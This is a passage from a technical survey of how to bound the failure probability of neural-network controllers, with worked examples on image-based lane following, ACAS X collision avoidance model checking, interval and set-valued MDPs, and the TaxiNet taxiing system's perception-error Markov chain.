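| Passes needed for a bound of 0.001, Hoeffding | 1,844,440 | 2,649,159 |
| Passes needed for a bound of 0.001, exact binomial | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The exact bound's advantage over the Hoeffding bound shrinks as more starts fail, so the choice of formula matters most for the best controllers. If 1,900 of 2,000 starts pass, the lower bounds on the probability of safety at 95 percent confidence are 0.920 (Hoeffding) and 0.941 (exact). If 1,000 pass, they are 0.470 and 0.481.

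The Hoeffding deduction lets an operator choose the horizon K after seeing the results, whereas the exact bound in its simple form requires K to be fixed in advance. Each start has a longest horizon for which the tool can verify it, and a related result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, gives the same deduction for all horizons at once. Both bounds require starts that played no part in training the controller.

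### The experiments

For each of the two path-following simulators, Ma and colleagues trained a generator on 20,000 images labelled with the vehicle's state. For the physical car, they labelled 400 images by hand and used them to adjust the lane-following generator. All three path-following generators produce grey images of 8 by 16 pixels, and the drone's generator produces images of 64 by 64 pixels. The drone's task was to avoid an obstacle, but its listed safety conditions cover only altitude, which must stay between 0.2 and 15 metres, and roll and pitch, which must not exceed 1.2 radians (about 69 degrees), so a bound on these conditions alone does not rule out a collision.

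The verification tool, α,β-CROWN, bounds the controller's output at each step, and the equations of motion then give the next set of states. The verified fraction cannot rise as K grows, because a start verified for 50 steps is also verified for 49. It falls partly because a longer run allows more real failures and partly because over-approximation accumulates. For example, if 2,000 starts passed at K = 10, 1,900 at K = 30 and 1,000 at K = 50, the lower bounds would be 0.970, 0.920 and 0.470.

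Ma and colleagues plotted these bounds against K and obtained considerably higher ones than with three existing methods of safe training. Their own method starts from a controller that already drives well and adds a penalty to its training objective. For path following, the penalty depends on the lower and upper bounds on the vehicle's offset after K steps:

penalty = (|lower bound| + |upper bound|) / (K − 1).

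Bounds of −0.2 and 0.6 metres after 11 steps give a penalty of 0.08, and bounds of −0.1 and 0.3 metres give 0.04. Training concentrates on starts that are hard to verify and gradually lengthens the horizon. In 100 simulated runs of 200 steps each, the resulting controllers still performed well. Both the driving score and the safety bounds were lower in the aircraft simulation when a diffusion model, another type of image generator, replaced the GAN.

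The penalty falls when the vehicle stays closer to the centre of the lane, but also when the network merely becomes easier to analyse. A higher bound after training therefore does not prove an equally large gain in safety. Comparing crash rates in simulation before and after training would help separate the two effects.

### What the proof adds to a simulated run

An assessor could skip the proof and simulate one run from each of the 2,000 starts under random visual conditions. If every run were safe, the exact binomial bound would put the failure probability below 0.0015 at 95 percent confidence, a much stronger result than the study's 0.030. This method needs neither an image generator nor a value for ε.

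The two bounds concern different probabilities, however. The bound from simulation applies to random starts when visual conditions are as frequent as in the simulator. For each start, the proof covers every condition that the generator can produce. Suppose that glare occurs in one run in 10,000 and always causes a crash. There is an 82 percent chance that 2,000 simulated runs include no glare, but the verification tool will not verify any start if the generator can produce glare. If the vehicle later moves to a place where glare affects one run in ten, the bound from simulation no longer applies, but a proof that covers glare is still valid.

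The proof can also reject a starting state because of a sequence of images that no vehicle will receive. It is most useful when an operator has examples of all the relevant visual conditions but cannot predict how often each will occur.

### Other stand-ins for the camera

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) applied an image generator to aircraft taxiing. It divided the starting states into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells and analysed all of them rather than a sample. This is feasible for two coordinates, but not for the seven that the drone's generator takes. The taxiing generator often produced images with artefacts when the latent variables were near the edge of their range, and such images can make a safe controller fail verification. Narrowing the range removes these images, but it may also remove the only close match for some real ones.

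Later work has made verification with generated images much more complete. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) studied a car that must brake for an obstacle, and divided its starting states into 10,000 cells. For an existing GAN that generates greyscale images, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found an unsafe run starting in each of the other 3,464, whereas the previous best method had left 3,868 cells undecided. The calculation took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

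This complete result applies to a GAN that imitates the camera poorly. Its images scored 0.449 for structural similarity to held-out frames from the driving simulator, where 1 is a perfect match. It reproduced the average brightness of the scene but lost its structure. Akinwande and colleagues built a generator that scored 0.713 with a fourteenth of the parameters, and its latent variables represent physical quantities such as lighting. With a colour version, they have so far resolved over 80 percent of the cells. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects any of these generators to a real camera.

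Better perception can also make verification harder. In about 10 hours of computing, Akinwande and colleagues verified 120 cells with a small network that misjudged distances by 0.38 metres on average. They verified only 10 cells with a larger network whose average error was 0.17 metres.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) drops the latent variables, so the generator produces only one image for each state. This removes unrealistic variation and simplifies the analysis. But the assumption of Ma and colleagues would then hold only if ε covered the difference between a sunny and a dark image of the same scene.

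If the scene is simple enough, verification does not need a learned generator. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) divide an image into objects, such as the two arms of a jointed pendulum, and calculate limits on every pixel's value as the objects rotate and shift. These limits give a guaranteed over-approximation of the images and therefore of the reachable states. The method requires an outline and a rule of motion for every object, which is realistic for the study's three simulated tasks but hardly for a street scene.

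### Conformal bounds on whole trajectories

These methods all require known equations of motion. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to predict the vehicle's future states. It then uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns errors on earlier cases into an error margin for the next one.

In the simplest version for trajectories, an assessor records the largest prediction error in each of n calibration runs. For a permitted miss rate α (a different quantity from the α above), the margin is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these errors. With 900 runs and α = 0.1, this is the 811th smallest. If the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that every ordering of the 901 runs is equally likely, its largest error stays within the margin with probability at least 0.9. The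 guarantee therefore covers all steps of the run together. The study uses a refined version that gives different steps different weights.

The alternative is to calculate a separate margin for each step and combine them with the union bound. For 50 steps and an overall miss rate of 0.1, each margin is allowed to fail in at most 0.2 percent of runs. With 1,000 calibration runs, the margin for each step is then the second-largest error recorded at that step. In most of the experiments, the two approaches gave nearly the same safety bound.

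The study then checks 2,000 new starting states. A start passes if the predicted trajectory, widened by the margin, avoids all unsafe states. The final bound is

(α̂ − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ).

With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a perfect score gives 0.829. On a pole-balancing task, existing training methods gave no useful bound beyond 20 steps, while the new method kept a high bound for at least 50 steps. Two of the existing methods also did well on drone tasks, but only because their drones learned to stay almost still.

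The 0.9 from conformal prediction is an average over random starts, random disturbances and random sets of calibration runs, so the margin could always hold for nine-tenths of the starts and never for the rest. The study's theorem assumes a probability of 0.9 for every individual start, which standard conformal prediction does not provide. If only the average is known, the runs where the margin fails may all come from starts that passed the check, so an assessor should subtract 0.1 instead of multiplying by 0.9. When half of the starts pass, the published formula gives 0.402, and subtraction gives 0.370. A bound multiplied by 1 − δ still needs a stated confidence level, because an unlucky sample of starts can make the bound too high.

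The data must also be exchangeable, and Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) point out in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* that data from feedback control often are not. Treating each whole run as a single trial, as in the docking study, avoids the problem if the controller and its surroundings stay the same. Retraining the controller would invalidate the old calibration runs. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) apply conformal prediction to whole runs of a simulated car in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*.

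*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) adds that a conformal set can be far from the full reachable set. At α = 0.1, up to a tenth of runs may leave the margin, and the method does not limit how far outside they go.

Conformal prediction could supply the missing ε for the image generator. An assessor would drive 999 complete runs, find the best-matching generated image for every frame, and record the largest mismatch in each run. The largest of these 999 values would bound the mismatch for every image in a new run with probability at least 0.999. This would replace an untested assumption with a measurement, but the guarantee would depend on how often different visual conditions occur, a dependence the worst-case treatment was designed to avoid.

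## Aircraft collision avoidance bounded by worst-case model checking

When two aircraft come too close, a collision avoidance system tells the pilot to climb, descend or carry on. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) looks up these advisories in a large table. A neural network trained to imitate such a table needs about a thousandth of the storage, but its weights don't show what it will advise in a given situation. Katz and colleagues computed an upper bound on the probability of a near mid-air collision when one of the two aircraft follows advice from a set of open-source networks loosely modelled on ACAS X.

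These networks receive altitudes and speeds instead of images, so the analysis needs no model of a camera. But both aircraft move partly at random, and reachable sets don't give the probability of a collision. Katz and colleagues therefore treat the encounter as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the chosen action. They can then use probabilistic model checking to compute the probability of reaching a given set of states.

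### A failure probability for every cell

Take the slippery square world again, where the agent has to avoid the pit but moves in its chosen direction with probability only 0.7. Once the verification tool has listed the possible actions in each cell, the calculation gives the value 1 to every cell that overlaps the pit and 0 to all others. It then repeatedly updates the value P(c) of each cell c outside the pit:

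P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σᵢ pᵢ · (max over c′ in Cᵢ of P(c′)).

Here A(c) is the list of possible actions, pᵢ is the probability of outcome i under action a, and Cᵢ is the set of cells the agent can reach if that outcome occurs. Cᵢ usually contains several cells, because a cell shifted by one unit rarely lines up with the grid. The rule assigns the outcome's whole probability to the worst cell in Cᵢ.

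Suppose the network chooses "up" in some cell, and the neighbouring cells currently have these values:

| Actual move | Probability | Values where the agent can land | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.7 | 0.03 to 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Left | 0.1 | 0.12 to 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Right | 0.1 | 0 to 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Down | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The value for "up" is 0.7 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.106. If the verification tool also lists "right" for this cell, the same four moves occur with different probabilities, and the value for "right" is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.1 × (0.13 + 0.13 + 0) = 0.040. The cell receives the larger value, 0.106, even if the network chooses "up" in only a very small part of it.

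Under the model, the value of a cell after k updates is at least the probability of falling into the pit within k steps from any point in the cell. This is true for k = 0. Suppose it is true for k, and take any point in a cell. The tool's list contains the action the network chooses there. Outcome i of that action moves the agent to a point in one of the cells in Cᵢ. The value of that cell is at least the probability of failure within k steps from the new point, and the value of the worst cell in Cᵢ is at least as large. The weighted sum is therefore at least the true probability of failure within k + 1 steps, and taking the maximum over the listed actions cannot lower it.

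Each cell has its own value, so the bound is higher for a policy that steers the system towards danger than for one that steers away from it.

### Two sources of excess

The bound can be far too high for two reasons. First, it uses the worst action on the cell's list, even if the network chooses that action in only a small part of the cell. If the network chooses "right" in almost all of the example cell, 0.040 would be a valid bound for most of its points. Second, it assumes that every move ends in the worst cell it could reach. If every move ended in the best cell instead, the value for "up" would be 0.7 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.033, less than a third of 0.106. As with reachable sets, the excess compounds from step to step.

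Smaller cells reduce both errors, but splitting all of them would take too much computation. Katz and colleagues therefore split a cell only where it is likely to help. Before model checking, an algorithm starts with one cell covering the whole state space and keeps splitting any cell that has more than one possible action, until that cell reaches a minimum size. This produces small cells along the network's decision boundaries and large ones elsewhere.

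The algorithm avoids many calls to the verification tool by first running the network at the corners of a cell. If the corners give different actions, the cell contains more than one, so the algorithm splits it without calling the tool, and only along the coordinates where neighbouring corners differ. If all corners agree, it still has to call the tool, because another action may occur inside. For the full aircraft model, this method took 656 seconds, compared with 2,500 seconds for splitting along every coordinate and an estimated 16,000 seconds for a uniform grid.

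During model checking, two further rules split a cell based on the computed probabilities. The first applies if one outcome can land in cells whose probabilities differ by more than a threshold, and the second applies if the probabilities for the cell's possible actions differ by more than that threshold. In the example, the largest difference between the cells where one outcome can land is 0.13 − 0.03 = 0.10, and the two actions differ by 0.106 − 0.040 = 0.066, so a threshold of 0.05 would trigger both rules.

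### The encounter model

The aircraft that receives the advisories is the ownship, and the other is the intruder. The state consists of the intruder's relative altitude (up to 8,000 feet above or below), the vertical rates of both aircraft (up to 100 feet per second in either direction), the time τ until they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally, and the previous advisory. The nine advisories range from "clear of conflict" to "strengthen climb to at least 2,500 feet per minute". Each previous advisory has its own network, with four inputs and five hidden layers of 25 neurons. A near mid-air collision occurs if the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically when τ reaches 0.

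Each step lasts one second. The intruder accelerates upwards at g/8, downwards at g/8 or not at all, each with probability one third, where g is the acceleration of gravity. The ownship responds to the previous advisory, which represents a short delay. After an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, it accelerates upwards at g/3 with probability 0.5, upwards at g/2 with probability 0.3, and in the wrong direction at g/3 with probability 0.2. Three possible accelerations for each aircraft give nine outcomes per step. The method requires a finite list of outcomes, so it can't handle Gaussian noise directly.

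The values start at 0 and rise, so k updates give a valid bound only for k steps. An encounter that starts at τ = 40 ends after 40 steps, so 40 updates are enough. For a system that runs indefinitely, stopping the updates early could leave the bound too low.

### From 1.0 to 0.0268

Katz and colleagues first fixed the intruder's descent rate at 90 feet per second, which is a difficult case, and computed the highest probability of a near mid-air collision over all cells at τ = 40. They split the cells along the decision boundaries in every run and varied only the splitting done during model checking.

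| Cells split when | Number of cells | Computing time | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further splitting | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Landing values differ by more than 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| Landing values differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| Landing values differ by more than 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Landing values or action values differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

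Knowing exactly which actions the network can choose did not by itself lower the bound from 1.0. Almost all of the improvement came from using smaller cells in a narrow band of states where a collision is imminent. The rule for action values then quadrupled the computing time but lowered the bound by only 12 percent, possibly because the earlier splitting had already dealt with most of the decision boundaries. A uniform grid at the finest resolution would have needed 236 million cells, about twenty times as many as were used.

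When the intruder's vertical rate was free to vary, the bound rose to 0.0605, and the calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. In the worst starting cell, the ownship descends at 99 to 100 feet per second and the intruder, about 660 feet below it, descends at 77 to 78 feet per second. This cell is at the edge of the modelled range of vertical rates. Katz and colleagues had to loosen one of the splitting thresholds during the run to save time, so part of the 0.0605 is probably excess, and they expect more computing to lower it. For two aircraft in level flight, the bound is 0.0473.

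They compared the bounds with two estimates that carry no guarantee. One applied ordinary model checking to the table that the networks imitate, interpolating between its entries. The other simulated 1,000 encounters from each of many starting points. All three methods gave high probabilities in the same parts of the state space. The bounds were slightly higher than the table's values and marked a slightly larger region as dangerous than the simulations did. This comparison can reveal bounds that are far too high but not ones that are slightly too high, because an estimate from 1,000 simulations will typically lie between 0.02 and 0.04 when the true probability is 0.03.

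Simulation takes much less computation, but it tests only selected starting states, and the worst one may lie between them. The model checking covers every state in the modelled range. At the start of the project, it also exposed an error in how the networks had been generated, which Katz and colleagues say would otherwise have been easy to overlook.

### What a bound of 0.0605 means

The guarantee depends on the assumed accelerations. Katz and colleagues' response model draws a new acceleration every second, independently of the last one. Under a climb advisory, the ownship accelerates the wrong way a fifth of the time but still accelerates upwards at g/4 on average, so other accelerations largely offset its mistakes. The model is therefore less pessimistic than the wrong-way rate suggests, although Katz and colleagues call it conservative.

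A real pilot who mistakes "climb" for "descend" may fly the wrong way for ten seconds in a row, but in the model this has a probability of 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. If one pilot in a hundred did this and it always ended in a near mid-air collision, the bound would have to rise by up to 0.01. An assessor could cover such cases by adding the pilot's state of mind to the model as another variable, but this would require more cells. The assumption that the intruder's accelerations are independent has the same weakness, because an aircraft that is levelling off accelerates steadily in one direction.

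The bound of 0.0605 also applies per encounter, not per flight hour. In the model, τ always counts down to 0, so every encounter brings the aircraft within 500 feet horizontally. To get an hourly bound, operators would have to multiply 0.0605 by the rate of such encounters. The result is about 0.00006 per flight hour if they occur once every 1,000 hours, and about 0.006 if they occur once every 10 hours.

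The figure of 0.0605 is the bound for the worst starting cell, not an average over encounters. The calculation produces a bound for every cell, so an assessor with an operational profile of real encounters could weight these bounds by how often each cell occurs, and perhaps obtain a much lower figure, without repeating the ten days of work.

The computation required is a harder problem to overcome because, as with any grid, the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of network inputs. Katz and colleagues say their method will not scale to controllers with image inputs.

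### Policies that choose at random

The collision avoidance networks always give the same advice in the same state. Many reinforcement-learning policies instead output a probability for each action and sample one. For such a policy, a list of the possible actions in each cell is useless because it usually contains every action, so the verifier has to determine how likely each action is.

Edoardo Bacci and David Parker at the University of Birmingham began with the simpler case of a deterministic network. In their first study, *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the randomness came from a faulty actuator that carried out each action twice with probability 0.2. They propagated boxes of states forwards from the starting region instead of using a fixed grid, and split each box into parts where the network chooses a single action. This avoids picking a worst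 landing cell, but the boxes can grow at each step and their number multiplies. For a pendulum, seven steps produced about 160,000 boxes, and 50 rounds of refinement raised this to 225,000.

Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to probabilistic policies with an interval Markov decision process, which gives each transition probability a lower and an upper limit instead of a single value. To obtain a safe bound, the solver uses the worst probabilities that respect all the limits and add up to 1, and these may differ at every step.

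Suppose that within one region of states, a driving policy accelerates with probability 0.1 to 0.3, coasts with probability 0.2 to 0.6 and brakes with probability 0.3 to 0.7. The resulting states have failure bounds of 0.5, 0.1 and 0, respectively. The solver first assigns each action its lower limit, for a total of 0.6. It then assigns the remaining 0.4, starting with the worst action. Acceleration gets 0.2, which brings it to its upper limit of 0.3, and coasting gets the other 0.2. The bound is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.19.

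The limits come from the network's final layer, which computes a score for each action. The policy turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. An optimization program finds the lowest and highest score of each action in the region. If one action scores between 1 and 2 and the only other action between 0 and 1, the first action's probability is at most e²/(e² + e⁰) = 0.881. The article's formula replaces the other action's lowest score with 1 minus that score, which would give a limit of 0.731 here. A state where the scores are 2 and 0 would exceed that limit, so the formula presumably contains a misprint.

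If the limits are too far apart, the algorithm samples 1,000 points in the region and looks for the cut that best separates high probabilities from low ones. It stops once the limits for every action differ by less than a chosen amount. Bacci and Parker tried several settings and several shapes of region on three tasks:

| Task | Steps | Highest bound obtained | Lowest bound obtained | Time for the lowest bound |
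|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a ball bouncing, large starting region | 20 | 0.63 | 0 | 33 min |
| Cruise control | 7 | 0.62 | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 69 min |

For the first two tasks, the bound for the same controller depended heavily on the analysis. Using rectangles gave a bound of 0.63 for the ball, while using octagons allowed the analysis to prove that the ball never stops bouncing within 20 steps. The highest bounds came from a shortcut that replaces a new region with an earlier one that contains it. This saves time but adds states that the system may never visit. An operator who saw only the bound of 0.62 for cruise control might reject a controller whose failure probability is at most 0.031.

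The short horizons limit what these results can support. In the cruise-control task, the car may start 3 metres behind another car, approaching it at 4 metres per second, and can brake at only 1 metre per second squared. It needs 8 metres to lose the excess speed, so it will collide in less than a second under any policy. A bound of 0.031 over the whole starting region is possible only because the seven-step horizon ends before the collision.

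In *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) handled Gaussian noise, which the collision avoidance method excludes. They assumed linear motion and computed only an upper limit on the probability of each transition between cells. Their basic rule multiplies each limit by the destination cell's failure bound and adds the results, without requiring the probabilities to sum to 1. In the driving example, this rule would give 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.21 instead of 0.19.

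The excess can be much larger. If a robot lands in region A with probability 0.9 from one edge of a cell, and in a distant region B with probability 0.9 from the opposite edge, the upper limits add up to 1.8. Sun and colleagues noticed that no single starting point can make both landings likely, so they merge A and B into one destination and, with a tolerance of 0.01, give it a limit of 0.91. Their bound applies to the chance of being in an unsafe state at one particular step. A claim about the whole run would need a further sum over time or a model in which the robot stops at the first collision.

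### Keeping each disturbance's probability fixed

Interval models have a similar weakness even when the probabilities must sum to 1. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) illustrates it with a system whose random disturbance falls into one of five equally likely ranges. From a given cell, the first range leads to region 1 or 2, the second to region 2 or 3, and so on up to region 5 or 6. No range always leads to the same region, so the lower limit on each region's probability is 0. The upper limits are 1/5 for regions 1 and 6 and 2/5 for the others.

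These limits allow a probability of 1/5 for region 1, 2/5 each for regions 2 and 3, and 0 for the rest. The real system can't behave like this, because the fifth range always leads to region 5 or 6. Let the failure bounds of the six regions be 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The interval model then gives 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.38.

Gracia and Lahijanian instead use a set-valued MDP, which keeps the probability of each disturbance range at exactly 1/5 and lets the solver choose only which of the two possible regions the system lands in for each range. The worst choices are regions 1 to 5, one for each range, so the bound is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1)/5 = 0.30. They proved that with the same cells and disturbance ranges, a set-valued model never gives a looser bound than an interval model. The set-valued model also needs no linear programming, since the solver only looks up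 the worst region for each range, but it takes more memory because it must store which regions are possible for each range.

In 2021, the aircraft study assigned each outcome's whole probability to the worst cell within reach. Gracia and Lahijanian later used essentially the same rule in their work on set-valued MDPs, although they say nobody had used such MDPs for systems with continuous states before. Their work adds a general theory, a treatment of continuous disturbances and a proof that the rule is at least as tight as the popular alternative.

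Their follow-up, *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026), shows that under certain conditions, smaller cells always bring the bound closer to the true probability for set-valued models, but they may not for interval models built from reachable sets. If the system's motion stretches a cell, the stretched cell overlaps several others however fine the grid is. The lower limits can then stay at 0, and the solver can still choose impossible distributions. In a temperature-control example with 20 steps, eight refinements brought the upper and lower bounds of the set-valued model to within 2 percentage points of each other but did not narrow the gap for the interval model.

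The convergence theorem does not cover the collision avoidance networks. It requires the next state to have a bounded probability density, so that no single point has positive probability, but the aircraft model has only nine possible next states, each with positive probability. The theorem also concerns controllers that the algorithm designs itself, whereas a trained network has decision boundaries that cut through cells. The bound of 0.0605 is still valid, but there is no proof that further splitting would bring it arbitrarily close to the true value.

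Lower limits of zero also matter for requirements without a time limit. Suppose a robot returns to its charging station at each step with a probability between 0.01 and 0.2. It will eventually return, whatever the exact values are. If the lower limit is 0 instead, the solver can set the probability to 0 at every step, and the robot may never return. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, call models without such zero limits stable and show that they can be verified with simpler methods.

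### Abstractions learned from data

All these calculations start from known transition probabilities or known equations of motion. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) needs only a black-box simulator. When the limits on transition probabilities are estimated from samples, the final bound holds only at a stated confidence level. Dividing each of four coordinates into 20 slices gives 160,000 cells, and the system may move from one cell to any of them. For 95 percent confidence in all the limits for one starting cell at once, a simple union bound allows each limit an error probability of only about 0.0000003, which makes the intervals wide.

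In *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026), Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues estimate the next value of each coordinate separately. In the same example this takes 4 × 20 = 80 estimates, and each may have an error probability of 0.0006. Across five control tasks with up to four coordinates, the method raised the guaranteed probability of success by up to 25 percentage points compared with an ordinary interval model and cut memory use by a factor of up to 23. It requires a known limit on how fast the next state can change with the current one, and the random disturbances of different coordinates must be independent.

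The aircraft model as written violates this last condition, because the same random acceleration changes both an aircraft's altitude and its vertical rate. A change of coordinates would fix this. Let h be the intruder's relative altitude and d the ownship's vertical rate minus the intruder's. In the published equations, the random terms cancel in h + d/2, whose next value is exactly h − d/2. An assessor could replace h with h + d/2, but the danger zone would then no longer line up with the sides of the cells.

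Extra coordinates also increase the amount of data needed to learn a system's behavior. In *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, Zhang and Soudjani (2025) estimate transition probabilities without assuming a particular form for the motion or the noise. Their error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(3 + d)), where n is the number of samples and d here is the number of coordinates. Halving the error therefore takes 2^(3 + d) times as much data, which is 32 times for two coordinates, 128 for four and 4,096 for nine.

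Interval models can also help before a controller is trained. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) uses one to compute a set of permitted actions for each state, instead of a single action. A controller can then optimize speed or energy use within these sets. Unlike certificates based on a one-step decrease condition, this method still requires a model with a transition probability for every pair of connected cells.

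## Aircraft taxiing by camera, modelled with measured perception errors

Katz and colleagues' model checking cannot handle a controller with image inputs, because no grid can cover all possible images. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, leave images out of the model. They studied TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. They measured how often TaxiNet misjudged the aircraft's position and heading in 11,108 labelled images, instead of allowing for the worst image a generator can produce. They put these error rates into a Markov chain, a model in which each state leads to the next with fixed probabilities. The local evidence is therefore a table of measured error rates rather than a proof, and the chain aggregates it over time.

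### From counts to probabilities

TaxiNet has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line, with average errors of 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

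Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the taxiway into five strips, each 3.2 metres wide, and the permitted headings into three ranges of about 23 degrees. They then count how TaxiNet classifies the images for each true position and heading. The result is a confusion matrix. The one for heading is:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
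| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the probabilities. When the aircraft is heading straight, TaxiNet classifies the heading as straight with probability 4,748/7,035 = 0.675, left with probability 0.304 and right with probability 0.021. In the same order, the probabilities are 0.043, 0.957 and 0 when the aircraft is heading left, and 0.377, 0.107 and 0.516 when it is heading right.

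At each step, the chain draws a position estimate and a heading estimate from the table rows for the aircraft's true state. The controller chooses a command, and a simple model of the aircraft's motion gives the next true state. The size of the tables depends only on the number of strips and heading ranges, so the method works for a network of any size. For simplicity, the chain draws the two estimates independently, though Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a joint table would be more precise.

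### How misreadings lead to a failure

The same group's *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) includes a version of the model with only three strips, small enough to follow by hand. The aircraft starts in the centre strip, heading straight. With probability 0.294, the controller turns right, mostly because TaxiNet wrongly estimates the heading as left and the controller corrects a nonexistent deviation. This turn puts the aircraft in the right-hand strip, heading right.

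If the controller turns right again, the aircraft exceeds the permitted angle. This happens if TaxiNet classifies the position as central (probability 0.398) and the heading as left (0.107), which has probability 0.398 × 0.107 = 0.043. The probability of exceeding this angle within two steps is therefore 0.294 × 0.043 = 0.0125. If the controller goes straight on instead, the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The probability of leaving the taxiway within two steps is 0.064, including a rarer path on the left-hand side.

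TaxiNet classifies 70 percent of headings correctly overall, but this average doesn't determine the failure probability, which depends on whether errors in one state take the aircraft to another where further errors are dangerous. The chain accounts for this.

### The run-time guard

A run-time guard checks each image before the controller uses the estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues searched for patterns of neuron values in TaxiNet's last hidden layers that tend to accompany a position error of more than 1 metre or a heading error of more than 5 degrees. One such pattern combines eight conditions on individual neurons. An image that produces one of these patterns fails the check, and the camera takes another image. After M failures in a row, the system stops and hands control to a fail-safe mechanism, such as the pilot.

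Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 passed, or 82.1 percent. Păsăreanu and colleagues built new confusion matrices from these images alone and put the new error rates into a second chain. They show the resulting failure probabilities only in charts. The approximate values below come from a hand calculation with the published code, for an aircraft that starts on the centre line and heads straight:

| Failure | Steps | Without guard | With guard |
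|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the taxiway | 4 | 0.0091 | 0.0040 |
| Over-turning | 4 | 0.0171 | 0.0076 |
| Leaving the taxiway | 30 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Over-turning | 30 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The guard more than halves both probabilities over four steps, but over 30 steps it lowers the probability of leaving the taxiway by only a third. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a short horizon sufficient because the system only steers between pairs of waypoints, but a taxi route has many such segments. If each of 20 segments takes four steps and starts from a perfect position, the unguarded aircraft has a 0.17 probability of leaving the taxiway during the route.

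The system stops when M images in a row fail the check. If the checks are independent, this happens with probability 0.179ᴹ. For M = 10, that is about 0.00000003 per step, or one in a million over 30 steps. But ten images taken in quick succession show nearly the same scene, so if glare or a shadow makes the first one fail, the next nine will probably fail too. In the extreme case, where the cause always outlasts the ten attempts, the system stops at the first step with probability 0.179.

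An assessor should also use one set of images to find the rules and another to estimate the new error rates, because rules chosen for removing many errors from one set will usually remove fewer from another.

None of the values in the table is a guaranteed upper bound. Coarse cells can move the taxiing model's result in either direction, whereas they can only raise the bound of Katz and colleagues, which assigns each outcome to the worst cell within reach. The three-strip version of the taxiing model gives a probability of 0.064 of leaving the taxiway within two steps, while the five-strip version gives only 0.0091 within four steps. Much of this difference probably arises because a turn moves the aircraft by a whole strip, which is 5.3 metres wide in the three-strip version and 3.2 metres wide in the five-strip version.

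### Confidence intervals for the whole property

The error rates are estimated from a set of images, and a different set would give different rates. Small errors in several rates can add up over a run, so the failure probability needs its own confidence interval. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated this interval with the model checker FACT. FACT treats each estimated probability as an unknown parameter, derives a formula for the failure probability in terms of these parameters, and calculates the formula's range when the parameters vary within limits set by the counts.

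Suppose, for example, that TaxiNet first classifies a straight heading as left and then classifies a right heading as left. The probability of this event is the product of two parameters, estimated as 0.304 × 0.107 = 0.0325. Giving each parameter a 97.5 percent interval provides 95 percent confidence in both together. The intervals are 0.292 to 0.316 and 0.091 to 0.123, so with that confidence the product lies between 0.027 and 0.039.

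The formula for a whole run becomes very large because each step multiplies in a position probability and a heading probability, so a term can have 8 factors after 4 steps and 60 after 30. An ordinary model checker, such as the PRISM tool used here, replaces the parameters with numbers and updates only one number per state at each step. PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps, while FACT could not go beyond 4 steps within two hours. At 4 steps, FACT's intervals for leaving the taxiway stayed below 0.04 at confidence levels from 95 to 99 percent, and those for over-turning stayed below 0.06. The intervals were narrower with the guard, even though it left fewer images, because rarer errors have less sampling variation.

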